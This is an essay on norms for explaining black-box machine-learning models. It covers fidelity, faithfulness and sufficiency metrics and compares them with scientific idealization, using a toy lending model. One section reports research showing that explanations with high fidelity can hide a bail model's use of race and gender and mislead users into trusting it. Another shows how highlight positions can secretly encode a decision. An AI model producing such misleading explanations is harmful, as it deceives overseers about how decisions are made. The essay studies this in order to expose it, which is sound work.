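# Norms for explanations of black-box models: fidelity, sufficiency and their rivals, compared with the norms of scientific idealization

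## What an explanation method does, and what it means to hold it to a norm

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many of these models are used to decide how to treat people, such as whether to approve a loan or admit a patient. The explanations are nearly always simpler than the models, so they leave things out, and some of what they state is false of the model. Researchers have therefore proposed requirements for a good explanation, including fidelity, faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and stability.

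Philosophers of science have an older way of judging simplified accounts. Idealizations, such as frictionless planes in physics and infinite populations in biology, are deliberate misrepresentations that serve some purpose, and nobody rejects a theory merely for containing one. Some philosophers now think explanations of machine-learning models should be judged the same way, and one of them, Emily Sullivan, holds that idealization has its own norms. Whether this approach helps depends on what explanation methods do.

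### Black boxes, and one small enough to print

A *black-box model* is a trained model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because a company treats its code as a trade secret or because the model is too complex. A deep neural network, for example, consists of layers of simple units, and each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and passes on a result. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights, and there can be hundreds of billions of them. An engineer can inspect every weight and still not know why the network rejected a particular applicant.

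One remedy is to use a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Where the black box does the job better or is already in use, people can still turn to *post hoc explanation*, an account of the model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model.

A toy lending model makes a better teaching example than a real black box, because nobody knows the right answer against which to check an explanation of the real one. The toy model, f, takes as input three yes-or-no facts about an applicant, so only eight different applicants are possible. The facts are whether the applicant has adequate income (x1), savings (x2) and a guarantor (x3), someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. The model approves if and only if x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan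 and colleagues, 2020) uses the same function in another form, approving when 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 is at least 0.5.

| Income x1 | Savings x2 | Guarantor x3 | 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 (refuse) |
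| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 (refuse) |

The applicant whose approval needs explaining is (1,1,1), who has all three.

### Four forms of explanation

A *surrogate* is a simpler model built to imitate the black box, either everywhere (a global surrogate) or near one input (a local surrogate). *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced TREPAN, an early method for building global surrogates, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN queries a neural network and grows a decision tree that approximates the network's answers. The best-known method for building local surrogates is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It works in four steps.

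1. *Perturb the input.* LIME redescribes the input in pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and makes many altered copies by switching some of the pieces off. Whatever stands in for a missing piece (a grey patch, a zero) is the *baseline*.
2. *Query the model.* It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs. It needs no access to the model's insides.
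3. *Weight the copies by closeness.* Each copy gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user chooses. Distant copies count for little.
4. *Fit a linear function.* It looks for the linear function g that minimizes the weighted sum of the squared gaps between f and g, with a cap on how many features g may use.

With three features there is no need to sample, since all eight inputs are on the table. Let D² be the number of facts that differ from the applicant's, and choose σ so that the weight halves with every difference. The applicant then has weight 1, the inputs one change away have 1/2, and so on down to 1/8 for (0,0,0). Weighted least squares gives

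g(x) = −0.30 + 0.89x1 + 0.22x2 + 0.22x3.

So income counts four times as much as savings or a guarantor. The threshold rule has the same proportions, but the match is a coincidence that depends on the chosen width. With equal weights on all eight inputs, the ratio drops to three.

LIME became popular because it exposed flaws in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out text, and anyone looking only at that figure would have trusted it. But when they applied LIME to one of its predictions, they found that the words with the most influence included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

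The coefficients of g also serve as an *attribution*, a list of numbers measuring how much each feature counted towards the output. Most attribution methods compute these numbers by comparing the model's output when a feature is present with its output when that feature is removed, as *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes. LIME's main rival among these methods is SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, the rule adds the features to the baseline one at a time and gives each feature the average change in output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. For the lender's applicant, with zeros as the baseline, income gets two thirds and the other two features get a sixth each.

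A *rationale* is a subset of the features, given without numbers as the reason for the output. "You were approved because of your income and your savings" is a rationale. In research on language models, the subset is usually a few words from the text.

The fourth form, a *counterfactual explanation*, describes a minimally changed input for which the model gives a different output. For (1,1,1) the nearest such input is (0,1,1), so the model would have refused this applicant without the income. A counterfactual can also serve as advice to someone the lender refused. The applicant (1,0,0), for example, would be approved with either savings or a guarantor.

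These forms can disagree even about a trivial model. In a poster on their work, Mothilal and colleagues use a rule that approves when 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1. LIME scores the first feature at 0.34 and the second at 0.07, while SHAP gives 0.69 and 0.28. Two methods based on counterfactuals score the features almost equally, one at 0.98 and 0.97 and the other at 1.00 and 0.98. Their scores are close because approval needs both features. Even when x1 is 1, it contributes only 0.45 to the sum, so a large enough drop in either feature leads to rejection.

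The gap matters more on real data. Mothilal and colleagues also examined a model that uses more than 200 features to predict whether a hospital will admit a patient. DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the triage features highest, while LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint highest and SHAP the demographic features. A hospital checking the model for bias would have quite different worries depending on which method it used. The forms of explanation are related, and *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* proves that a Shapley-based attribution and one based on counterfactual frequencies coincide when the counterfactuals meet certain conditions, but this does not reconcile the hospital's three rankings.

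### Norms and metrics

Choosing among the three depends on a view of what an explanation ought to be. A *norm* is a requirement that an explanation ought to meet, and a *metric* is a procedure for scoring how well the explanation meets it.

Fidelity, for instance, is the norm that a surrogate's outputs should agree with those of the model it imitates. The rate of agreement is a metric, and it can vary with how we count even when the surrogate and the norm stay the same. Suppose the surrogate g approves whenever its value is at least one half. It then matches f on seven of the eight inputs, or 88%. The exception is (1,0,0), an applicant with an income and nothing else, where g is 0.59 but f refuses. If we weight the inputs as LIME does, agreement rises to 93%, because (1,0,0) is two changes away from the applicant being explained and so gets little weight. Among people with adequate income,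 the only ones with any chance of a loan, agreement falls to three in four.

Defending a metric means showing that it tracks the norm, but defending the norm itself means saying what the explanation is for. People want different things from an explanation, so one that serves one person may be useless to another. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to hear that it was saving a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

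People's approval is an unreliable test of an explanation, for two reasons. First, people accept an empty reason as long as it has the grammatical form of one, as the psychologist Ellen Langer found in a 1978 experiment cited by Gilpin and colleagues. Second, an explanation that looks wrong may be accurate. A heatmap over a medical scan may highlight the name of the hospital instead of the tumour because the explanation is faulty or because the model is, and a doctor can't tell which from the picture.

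### Where the norms came from

The requirements are older than the current methods. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN, drew conclusions from handwritten if-then rules, and the first explanation programs paraphrased those rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a history of the subject, gives the example of XPLAIN, a program for drug therapy. A doctor who asked why it requested a calcium level was told that it had to check for sensitivities before beginning therapy. Such paraphrases were true to the program, more or less by construction, but they were often no use to the doctor, because some rules existed only to make the software run and the medical reasons behind others were not in the code.

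Early lists of requirements therefore include both accuracy about the system and usefulness to the user. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, give nine requirements and put fidelity first: an explanation "must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning". They conclude that the program must generate its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems, because text programmers write in advance becomes outdated as the system changes. Most of the other eight requirements concern conversation and maintenance, such as answering follow-up questions, taking account of what the user already knows, and being easy to extend.

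William Swartout and Johanna Moore published another set of desiderata in 1993. Chari, Gruen and colleagues build on it in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), where they call an explanation sufficient when it contains what the user needs to carry out a task. In most technical work on black boxes, sufficiency now means that certain features are enough to fix the model's output. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), "accuracy sufficiency" means being accurate enough for the context.

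Fidelity also changed its meaning when the field moved from hand-written rules to neural networks. In four years it went from reflecting a system's reasoning to matching its answers. A network has no rules to paraphrase, so researchers began to extract rules from it. A 1995 survey by Robert Andrews and two colleagues set the standard for judging these rules, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports the survey's four criteria with their usual measures. Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network agree, and accuracy is the percentage that the rules classify correctly. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples alike. Researchers measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

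Zhou also noticed that two of the four criteria, fidelity and accuracy, can conflict. Suppose that the applicant (1,0,0), whom f refuses, would in fact have repaid the loan. Rules that copy the refusal gain fidelity but lose accuracy, and rules that approve the applicant do the reverse. No extraction method can avoid this, because wherever the network is wrong, the rules can't match both the network and the truth. Zhou argues that the choice depends on what the rules are for. Someone who wants a good readable classifier, and uses the network only as a means to it, should drop fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy. This seems right, and it is an early example of a norm ceasing to apply when the purpose behind it changes.

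### The present lists

The lists have since multiplied. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) identified 362 publications on scoring explanations automatically, leaving out studies with human subjects. They sort the metrics into 41 groups under seven desiderata: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They place sufficiency under fidelity, though other authors treat it as a separate requirement.

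They also tabulate 30 earlier reviews and show no named desiderata for fourteen of them. Of the other sixteen, six list "fidelity", five list "faithfulness" and three list "correctness", which look like names for roughly the same demand. One review sorts its metrics by similarity, exactness and fruitfulness. Two others use a scheme of twelve properties that all begin with C. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adds another list, which includes understandability and correctness as requirements for systems that explain their own behaviour.

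Using one label for conflicting ideas is worse than using different labels for one idea, and "completeness" is used in conflicting ways. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) treats completeness as part of fidelity, so a faithful explanation must give enough information to compute the output for a given input. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats it as separate from fidelity, so leaving out secondary factors reduces only completeness, provided that what remains is true of the model. For example, the lender might tell the applicant, "Your income was decisive. Without it, we would have refused you." This is true, but income alone gets nobody a loan, so the statement gives too little information to work out the decision and meets the 2025 definition of fidelity but not the 2020 one.

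Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish whether an explanation matches a model's outputs from whether it correctly describes how the model reaches them. In the lender example, the and-or rule and the threshold rule agree on all eight inputs, so each is a perfect surrogate for the other. But if the lender's software adds up points, an explanation in which it first checks income and then looks for savings or a guarantor describes steps the software never takes.

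## Fidelity as agreement with the model's outputs

For a model that answers yes or no, the simplest measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) write this share as 1 − L, where L is the average loss over the data and each disagreement counts as a loss of 1.

### Two measures, one surrogate

Suppose a surrogate for the toy lender uses only income and approves if x1 = 1. It makes the same decisions as the LIME surrogate with a cut-off at one half, so it too matches f on seven of the eight applicants, all except (1,0,0).

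Agreement can be high even for a surrogate that refuses everybody, which scores 63% here and would score 95% on a lender that refuses 95% of its applicants. The F1 score, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists alongside plain agreement, is harder to inflate this way. It equals 2a/(2a + b), where a is the number of approvals that surrogate and model share and b is the number of disagreements. The income rule scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the surrogate that refuses everybody scores 0.

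When the surrogate's output is a number, the usual measures are the squared error and R². To get R², divide the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared deviations of f from its own average, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that always outputs the average has an R² of 0. Fitting a linear function to all eight applicants by least squares gives

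s(x) = −0.25 + 0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.25x3.

| Applicant | f | "Approve if x1 = 1" | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agreement | | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 (approve above 0.5) |
| R² | | 0.47 | 0.73 |

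If s approves whenever its value is strictly above 0.5, it matches f on every applicant. Yet its R² is only about 0.73, because its squared errors add up to 0.5 against a total sum of squares of 1.875. The perfect match also depends on the threshold being strict. The applicant (1,0,0) scores exactly 0.5, so approving at 0.5 or more would bring agreement back down to seven in eight.

Which measure to use depends on what people will do with the surrogate. The R² matters to someone who reads the coefficients, but not to someone who only wants to predict decisions. In f, a guarantor turns a refusal into an approval for people with an income and no savings, and makes no difference to anyone else. The guarantor coefficient of 0.25 is the average of one case in which a guarantor changes the decision and three in which it doesn't, so it looks like a modest bonus that no applicant gets.

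### Global and local fidelity

These scores cover every possible applicant, so they measure *global* fidelity. *Local* fidelity is agreement near one input. If "near" means at most one changed fact, the income rule has perfect local fidelity around (1,1,1), because f, like the rule, also refuses (0,1,1) and approves (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). Around (1,0,0), the rule agrees with f on three inputs out of four, but it is wrong about the applicant who wants the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this holds only when global agreement is perfect, since a surrogate with 99% global fidelity can still be wrong about a particular applicant.

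LIME gives up on global agreement from the start. Its explanation of the output for x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g).

- *G* is the family of simple models on offer, such as linear functions or short decision trees, and *g* is one member of it.
- *πx* is the weighting of the altered copies by their closeness to x.
- *L(f, g, πx)* is the local loss, LIME's weighted sum of squared gaps.
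- *Ω(g)* is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features with a non-zero coefficient.

The penalty can change which features the applicant's explanation mentions. Take (1,1,1) again, with weights that halve for every changed fact. The best constant has a loss of 0.81, and adding income cuts this to 0.22. Adding savings and a guarantor reduces the loss by only 0.037 each. If Ω adds 0.03 per feature, the best explanation uses all three features, but if it adds 0.05, the best explanation is 0.89x1, which mentions only income. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features at K by making the penalty zero up to K features and infinite beyond that. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so they picked K features with a standard selection method and then fitted the coefficients.

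Sometimes no member of G is faithful to the model. One example from Ribeiro and colleagues is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image by greying out patches, and a list of patches cannot convey that the model relied on the colour of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear near an input that every linear surrogate fits badly even there. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result, which seems a minimal requirement.

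In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) describe the same trade-off between discrepancy and size for explanations of deep learning in general. In their view, the right balance depends on the user. Someone debugging a model needs more detail than someone deciding whether to trust one prediction.

### The 85% figure

Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that the best method in accuracy tests "only approached 85% agreement with the black-box model", and that LIME often scored lower. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black boxes at all, because explanations of them have imperfect fidelity.

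Sullivan's source is *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MUSE, a method that summarizes a whole model in two levels of if-then rules. The outer rules pick out a group, such as patients who smoke, and the inner rules give the model's predictions within it. Like LIME, MUSE trades fidelity against complexity, but it measures fidelity by counting disagreements with the model only among cases that satisfy some rule. An empty set of rules would have no disagreements, so the objective needs another term that rewards covering as many cases as possible.

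The same team's earlier version, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), shows how the number arose. The black box was a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. The rules reached about 85% agreement with only five groups, while LIME needed about 20 local models to do as well. So 85% is the agreement at one level of complexity on one dataset, not a limit on what explanations can achieve. Lakkaraju and Bastani later got above 97% with an extension of MUSE, though their black box was an easier target because it was itself a set of if-then rules.

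### Which neighbours count

A local fidelity score means little unless the neighbourhood is specified. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all fit a simple function g to the model f by minimizing the expected loss between them over random perturbations of the input. The methods differ only in the perturbations and the loss they use. For example, LIME switches features off, while SmoothGrad adds a little random noise and averages the gradients, which are the slopes of the model's output with respect to each feature.

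Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem from this. It assumes a valid loss, meaning one that is zero over a neighbourhood only if f and g agree throughout it. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss, over all inputs, that any member of G achieves. Then any explanation from G, however small its loss in one neighbourhood, has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood. The proof enlarges the first neighbourhood until it includes the input on which the explanation does worst.

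We can compute the bound for the lender. Every linear function differs from f by at least 1/3 on at least one of the eight applicants, so with squared error d(f, G) is 1/9. The function g = x1 matches f exactly on (1,1,1) and on every applicant who differs from it in one feature, but it is off by 1 on (1,0,0).

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only one bad input, and perhaps nobody cares about that input. It also guarantees nothing when G contains the model, because d(f, G) is then zero. If we let G include linear functions with a cut-off, f itself becomes a member. Even so, "the most faithful explanation" is in practice an incomplete description, like "the nearest shop" without a starting place.

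Experiments by Han and colleagues show that the choice of test goes a long way towards determining which explanation method does best. They took 100 predictions by a neural network on World Health Organization data about life expectancy and disturbed the features that each method had ranked as least important. The better the ranking, the less the prediction should change. When they set the features to zero, LIME and SHAP were among the best methods, and SmoothGrad did worse. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

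Han and colleagues propose a sanity check called *model recovery* to narrow the choice of methods. If the black box already belongs to G, the method should return it. With continuous inputs and a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the model's weights, but LIME and SHAP return each weight multiplied by the corresponding input value. The check excludes some methods for a given type of data, but it doesn't determine which neighbourhood a loan applicant ought to care about, which they leave to the context.

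### Whether an explanation rules anything out

People usually want to apply an explanation to more than one input. An applicant who learns that income was decisive will draw conclusions about next year's application, and perhaps about a neighbour's. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues asked when such conclusions are safe.

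Their definition starts from the set of models that the recipient considers possible. Seeing the output for x eliminates every model that would have given a different output, and the explanation may eliminate more. The explanation is *informative* if, for large enough random samples of other inputs, there is a positive probability that the models left after the explanation can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than the models left after seeing the output alone. This is a weak requirement, but an "explanation" that merely repeats the output fails it, although Günther and colleagues call it "perfectly faithful".

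Several standard methods fail too, unless the recipient knows that the model is simple. The theorems assume that the inputs are numerical, that their distribution has a positive density, and that the explanation is calculated exactly. The theorem on gradients also assumes that the input space is closed and bounded, and the others restrict the outputs of trees and classifiers to the range from −1 to 1.

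| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose slope is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP, averaging over the removed features | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor (a region around x in which a stated share of inputs get the same output) | a tree of any depth, if the share is below 100% | a tree of limited depth, or a tree of any depth if the share is 100% |
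| Some counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | | any of the above |

The negative results all use the same method. If the class of possible models is rich enough, one can alter any model in it in tiny regions so that it yields the explanation in question, without changing its outputs on any given finite sample. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the method works for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided that they don't overlap). The nearest counterfactual is an exception because it guarantees that every input closer to x gets the same output as x. But practical algorithms search by rules of thumb and aren't guaranteed to find the nearest one.

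The results depend on inputs that vary continuously, where a single point has zero probability. In the eight-applicant lender example, by contrast, learning that f refuses (0,1,1) settles one output in eight. The results also assume a demanding standard, which credits an explanation only for what it rules out with certainty. Someone who thinks that most trained models are fairly smooth can still learn something from a gradient, but Günther and colleagues leave such probable inferences to future work. They also accept that local explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data.

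But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs more than a hunch that the model is smooth. Günther and colleagues recommend supplying facts about the model's complexity along with the explanation. In the lender example, suppose the applicant also knows one such fact, that having more never counts against anyone. Then the refusal of (0,1,1) implies that all four applicants without an income are refused, because the other three have less.

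### A feature the model never reads

Many fidelity scores measure agreement on recorded cases, which leave out some combinations of features. Suppose the lender also records a fourth fact about each applicant, x4, which is 1 if the applicant has a job and which the model f ignores. Suppose too that everyone in the records with an adequate income has a job and nobody else does, so x4 always equals x1. The surrogate "approve if x4 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1" then agrees with f in every recorded case, so it has perfect fidelity on the data even though it relies on a feature that f ignores.

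Four yes-or-no facts allow sixteen kinds of applicant, eight of which never occur in the records. The surrogate agrees with f on only two of those eight. Among the other six, it refuses a pensioner with a good income, savings and no job, whom f approves. It also approves an applicant with savings who takes a badly paid job because the explanation suggested that a job was what mattered, but f still refuses this person.

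Schuster and Boge point out that methods that work from a model's outputs may pick up correlations in the data, and that several methods can agree and all be wrong. So neither more data of the same kind nor a second method would reveal the error.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used the same construction to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their proof, the model uses a forbidden feature, the explanation uses a permitted one, and the two features are always equal. A second theorem covers explanations with imperfect fidelity. Suppose that the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model at a rate L, and that the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with it at a rate εR. Suppose also that keeping those features out of an explanation of this substitute model lowers agreement by εA. Then some explanation omits the forbidden features and disagrees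 with the original model at a rate of at most L + 2εR + εA. If users tolerate that much disagreement, and otherwise judge a model by the features they see in the explanation, they will trust a model that they would have rejected if they had known which features it used.

To find out whether people do judge that way, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions. They showed the students the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and asked which ones a model should and shouldn't use. The students unanimously rejected race and gender, and their top choices for inclusion were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two top choices. They generated three explanations of it, showed each of 41 students either one explanation or the model itself,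 and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity on test data | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two favourites | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two favourites only | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelities lie within 1.6 points of one another, while trust ranges from 10% to 88%. With about ten students per group, the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The students' written reasons also dealt mainly with whether race and gender appeared. A separate group of six could query the model, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

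Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Strictly, nobody lied to them, since a surrogate's fidelity score measures only agreement with the model's outputs and doesn't show which features the model uses. Even so, most of the students who saw explanations that didn't mention race concluded that the model was fit to deploy.

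## Faithfulness as truth about what the model does

The surrogate that bases its predictions on employment matches the lender's model in every recorded case, but anyone who concludes from it that the model uses employment is wrong. The surrogate violates the norm of *faithfulness*, which requires an explanation's claims about how the model behaves or computes to be true. Fidelity is narrower because it compares outputs, and only a surrogate has outputs to compare. A heatmap or a sentence has no such outputs but can still misdescribe the model.

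### Plausible explanations and useful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A program that learns from human-written explanations will produce plausible text, but nothing in its training guarantees that the text is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

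They argue that researchers should not ask people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a heatmap for text that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users distrust the outputs explained by punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the heatmap never identifies the words that mattered to the model's output. The example is contrived, since a program that drew such heatmaps would have to detect when the model was wrong, but it shows that a useful explanation can be false. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,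 accordingly lists utility as a separate dimension from faithfulness and plausibility.

Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them across several language models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o rating plausibility. The sample was small, and a correlation across models wouldn't help the judge, who has one explanation of one prediction.

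### Truth needs a definite claim

We can check whether an explanation is true only after settling what it claims, and an attribution or rationale alone doesn't settle that. Take the approved applicant (1,1,1) and the rationale "savings and a guarantor". The rationale is true if it means that the approval depended on them, because the toy model f refuses (1,0,0), but false if it means that they were enough for approval, because f refuses (0,1,1).

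The applicant's Shapley values (2/3 for income and 1/6 each for savings and a guarantor) are just as ambiguous. They correctly put income first if read as a ranking, but all three are wrong if read as predictions of how far the output would fall if one fact were missing. Removing income lowers the output by 1, while removing only savings or only the guarantor doesn't lower it at all.

The ambiguity causes trouble even where researchers thought they had guaranteed faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers built in two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor chooses the class from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could choose the class itself and encode that choice in the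 highlights, for example by highlighting the start of a text for one class and the end for the other.

To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess the decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one model on film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They note that the predictor could therefore have used the positions, though the result doesn't prove that it did. Most people would take the highlights to show that the predictor decided by what these words mean, which may be false of such a model even though it saw only these words. They call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete", and propose to complete it by requiring an explanation to be true as people understand it.

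### One formula for eight metrics

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, locate the incompleteness more precisely. They consider explanations of a single output that take the form of an attribution or a rationale, and they write the metrics for such explanations in one form, which they call the *faithfulness functional*. Let x be the input, e the explanation, and s the model's score for the output that needs explaining, such as the probability of the class it predicted. Then

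Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of [ℓ(ω; s)].

- *ν* supplies the *comparisons*. Each draw ω from it fixes an altered input x′ to set beside x, for instance x without the features that e ranks highest.
- *ℓ* is the *assessment*, which scores how far the model's response to x′ favours the explanation. A metric might reward a large fall in the score, or no change at all.
- *A* is the *aggregation*, which combines the assessments into one number. It is usually the mean.

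Shanklin and colleagues add conditions that keep the parts separate. The rule for choosing comparisons may not use the model's scores any further, and the assessment may use the model only through s(x) and s(x′). They count a metric as successfully rewritten if the new formula ranks every pair of explanations in the same order as the original.

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows how this works. It treats an attribution φ as a set of predictions about how the score will change:

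INFD(φ) = E over I ~ μ of [(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution μ that the tester chooses. The product φ·I is the fall in the score predicted from the attribution, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. In the functional, the comparison is x′ = x − I, the assessment is minus the squared error, and the aggregation is the mean.

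Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this way and sort them into three families. Metrics of *correspondence* test whether the attribution's numbers track changes in the score. Metrics of *dependence* test whether disturbing the identified features changes the score. Metrics of *retained support and invariance* test whether the identified features maintain the score, or whether the score stays the same when the other features change.

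| Family | Metric | Altered inputs | Response that favours the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | x after a random change | The score changes by the predicted amount |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | x with random sets of features, all of one size, set to the baseline | The score falls further when the removed features have larger attributions |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | x without the rationale | The score falls |
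| Dependence | AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | x with more and more features replaced, highest-ranked first | The score falls early |
| Dependence | PGI (prediction gap on important features) | x with noise in the top-ranked features | The score moves, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC (area under the curve) | A blurred image with pixels restored, highest-ranked first | The score recovers early |
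| Retained support and invariance | PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | x with noise in all but the top-ranked features | The score stays where it is |

Seven of the eight take the mean, and faithfulness correlation takes the correlation between the falls in the score and the summed attributions.

Even within one metric, the choice of comparisons can change which explanation scores better. For the applicant (1,1,1), the Shapley values can be compared with a simpler attribution, (1,0,0), which gives all the credit to income. If one fact is removed at random, each with equal probability, the simple attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 1/18. If two facts are removed, with each pair equally likely, the simple attribution has 1/3 and the Shapley values have 1/6. The simple attribution does worse in the second case because the applicant is refused the loan when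 both savings and the guarantor are removed, whereas the attribution predicts no change.

### A ranking reversed

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model score and some input, there are two explanations that the metrics rank in opposite orders of faithfulness.

They construct one small model to prove that no two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent. The model has four yes-or-no features, the input is (1,1,1,1), and the baseline is all zeros. The score for the full input is 20. Removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Removing the first two features leaves a score of 6, but removing the last two leaves only 1. Each of the last two matters little alone because the other can stand in for it, much as savings and a guarantor can stand in for each other for the lender.

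The table compares three attributions. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the other two metrics treat the two highest-ranked features as the rationale.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall if only the top two remain (sufficiency, lower is better) | Fall if the top two go (comprehensiveness, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
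| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

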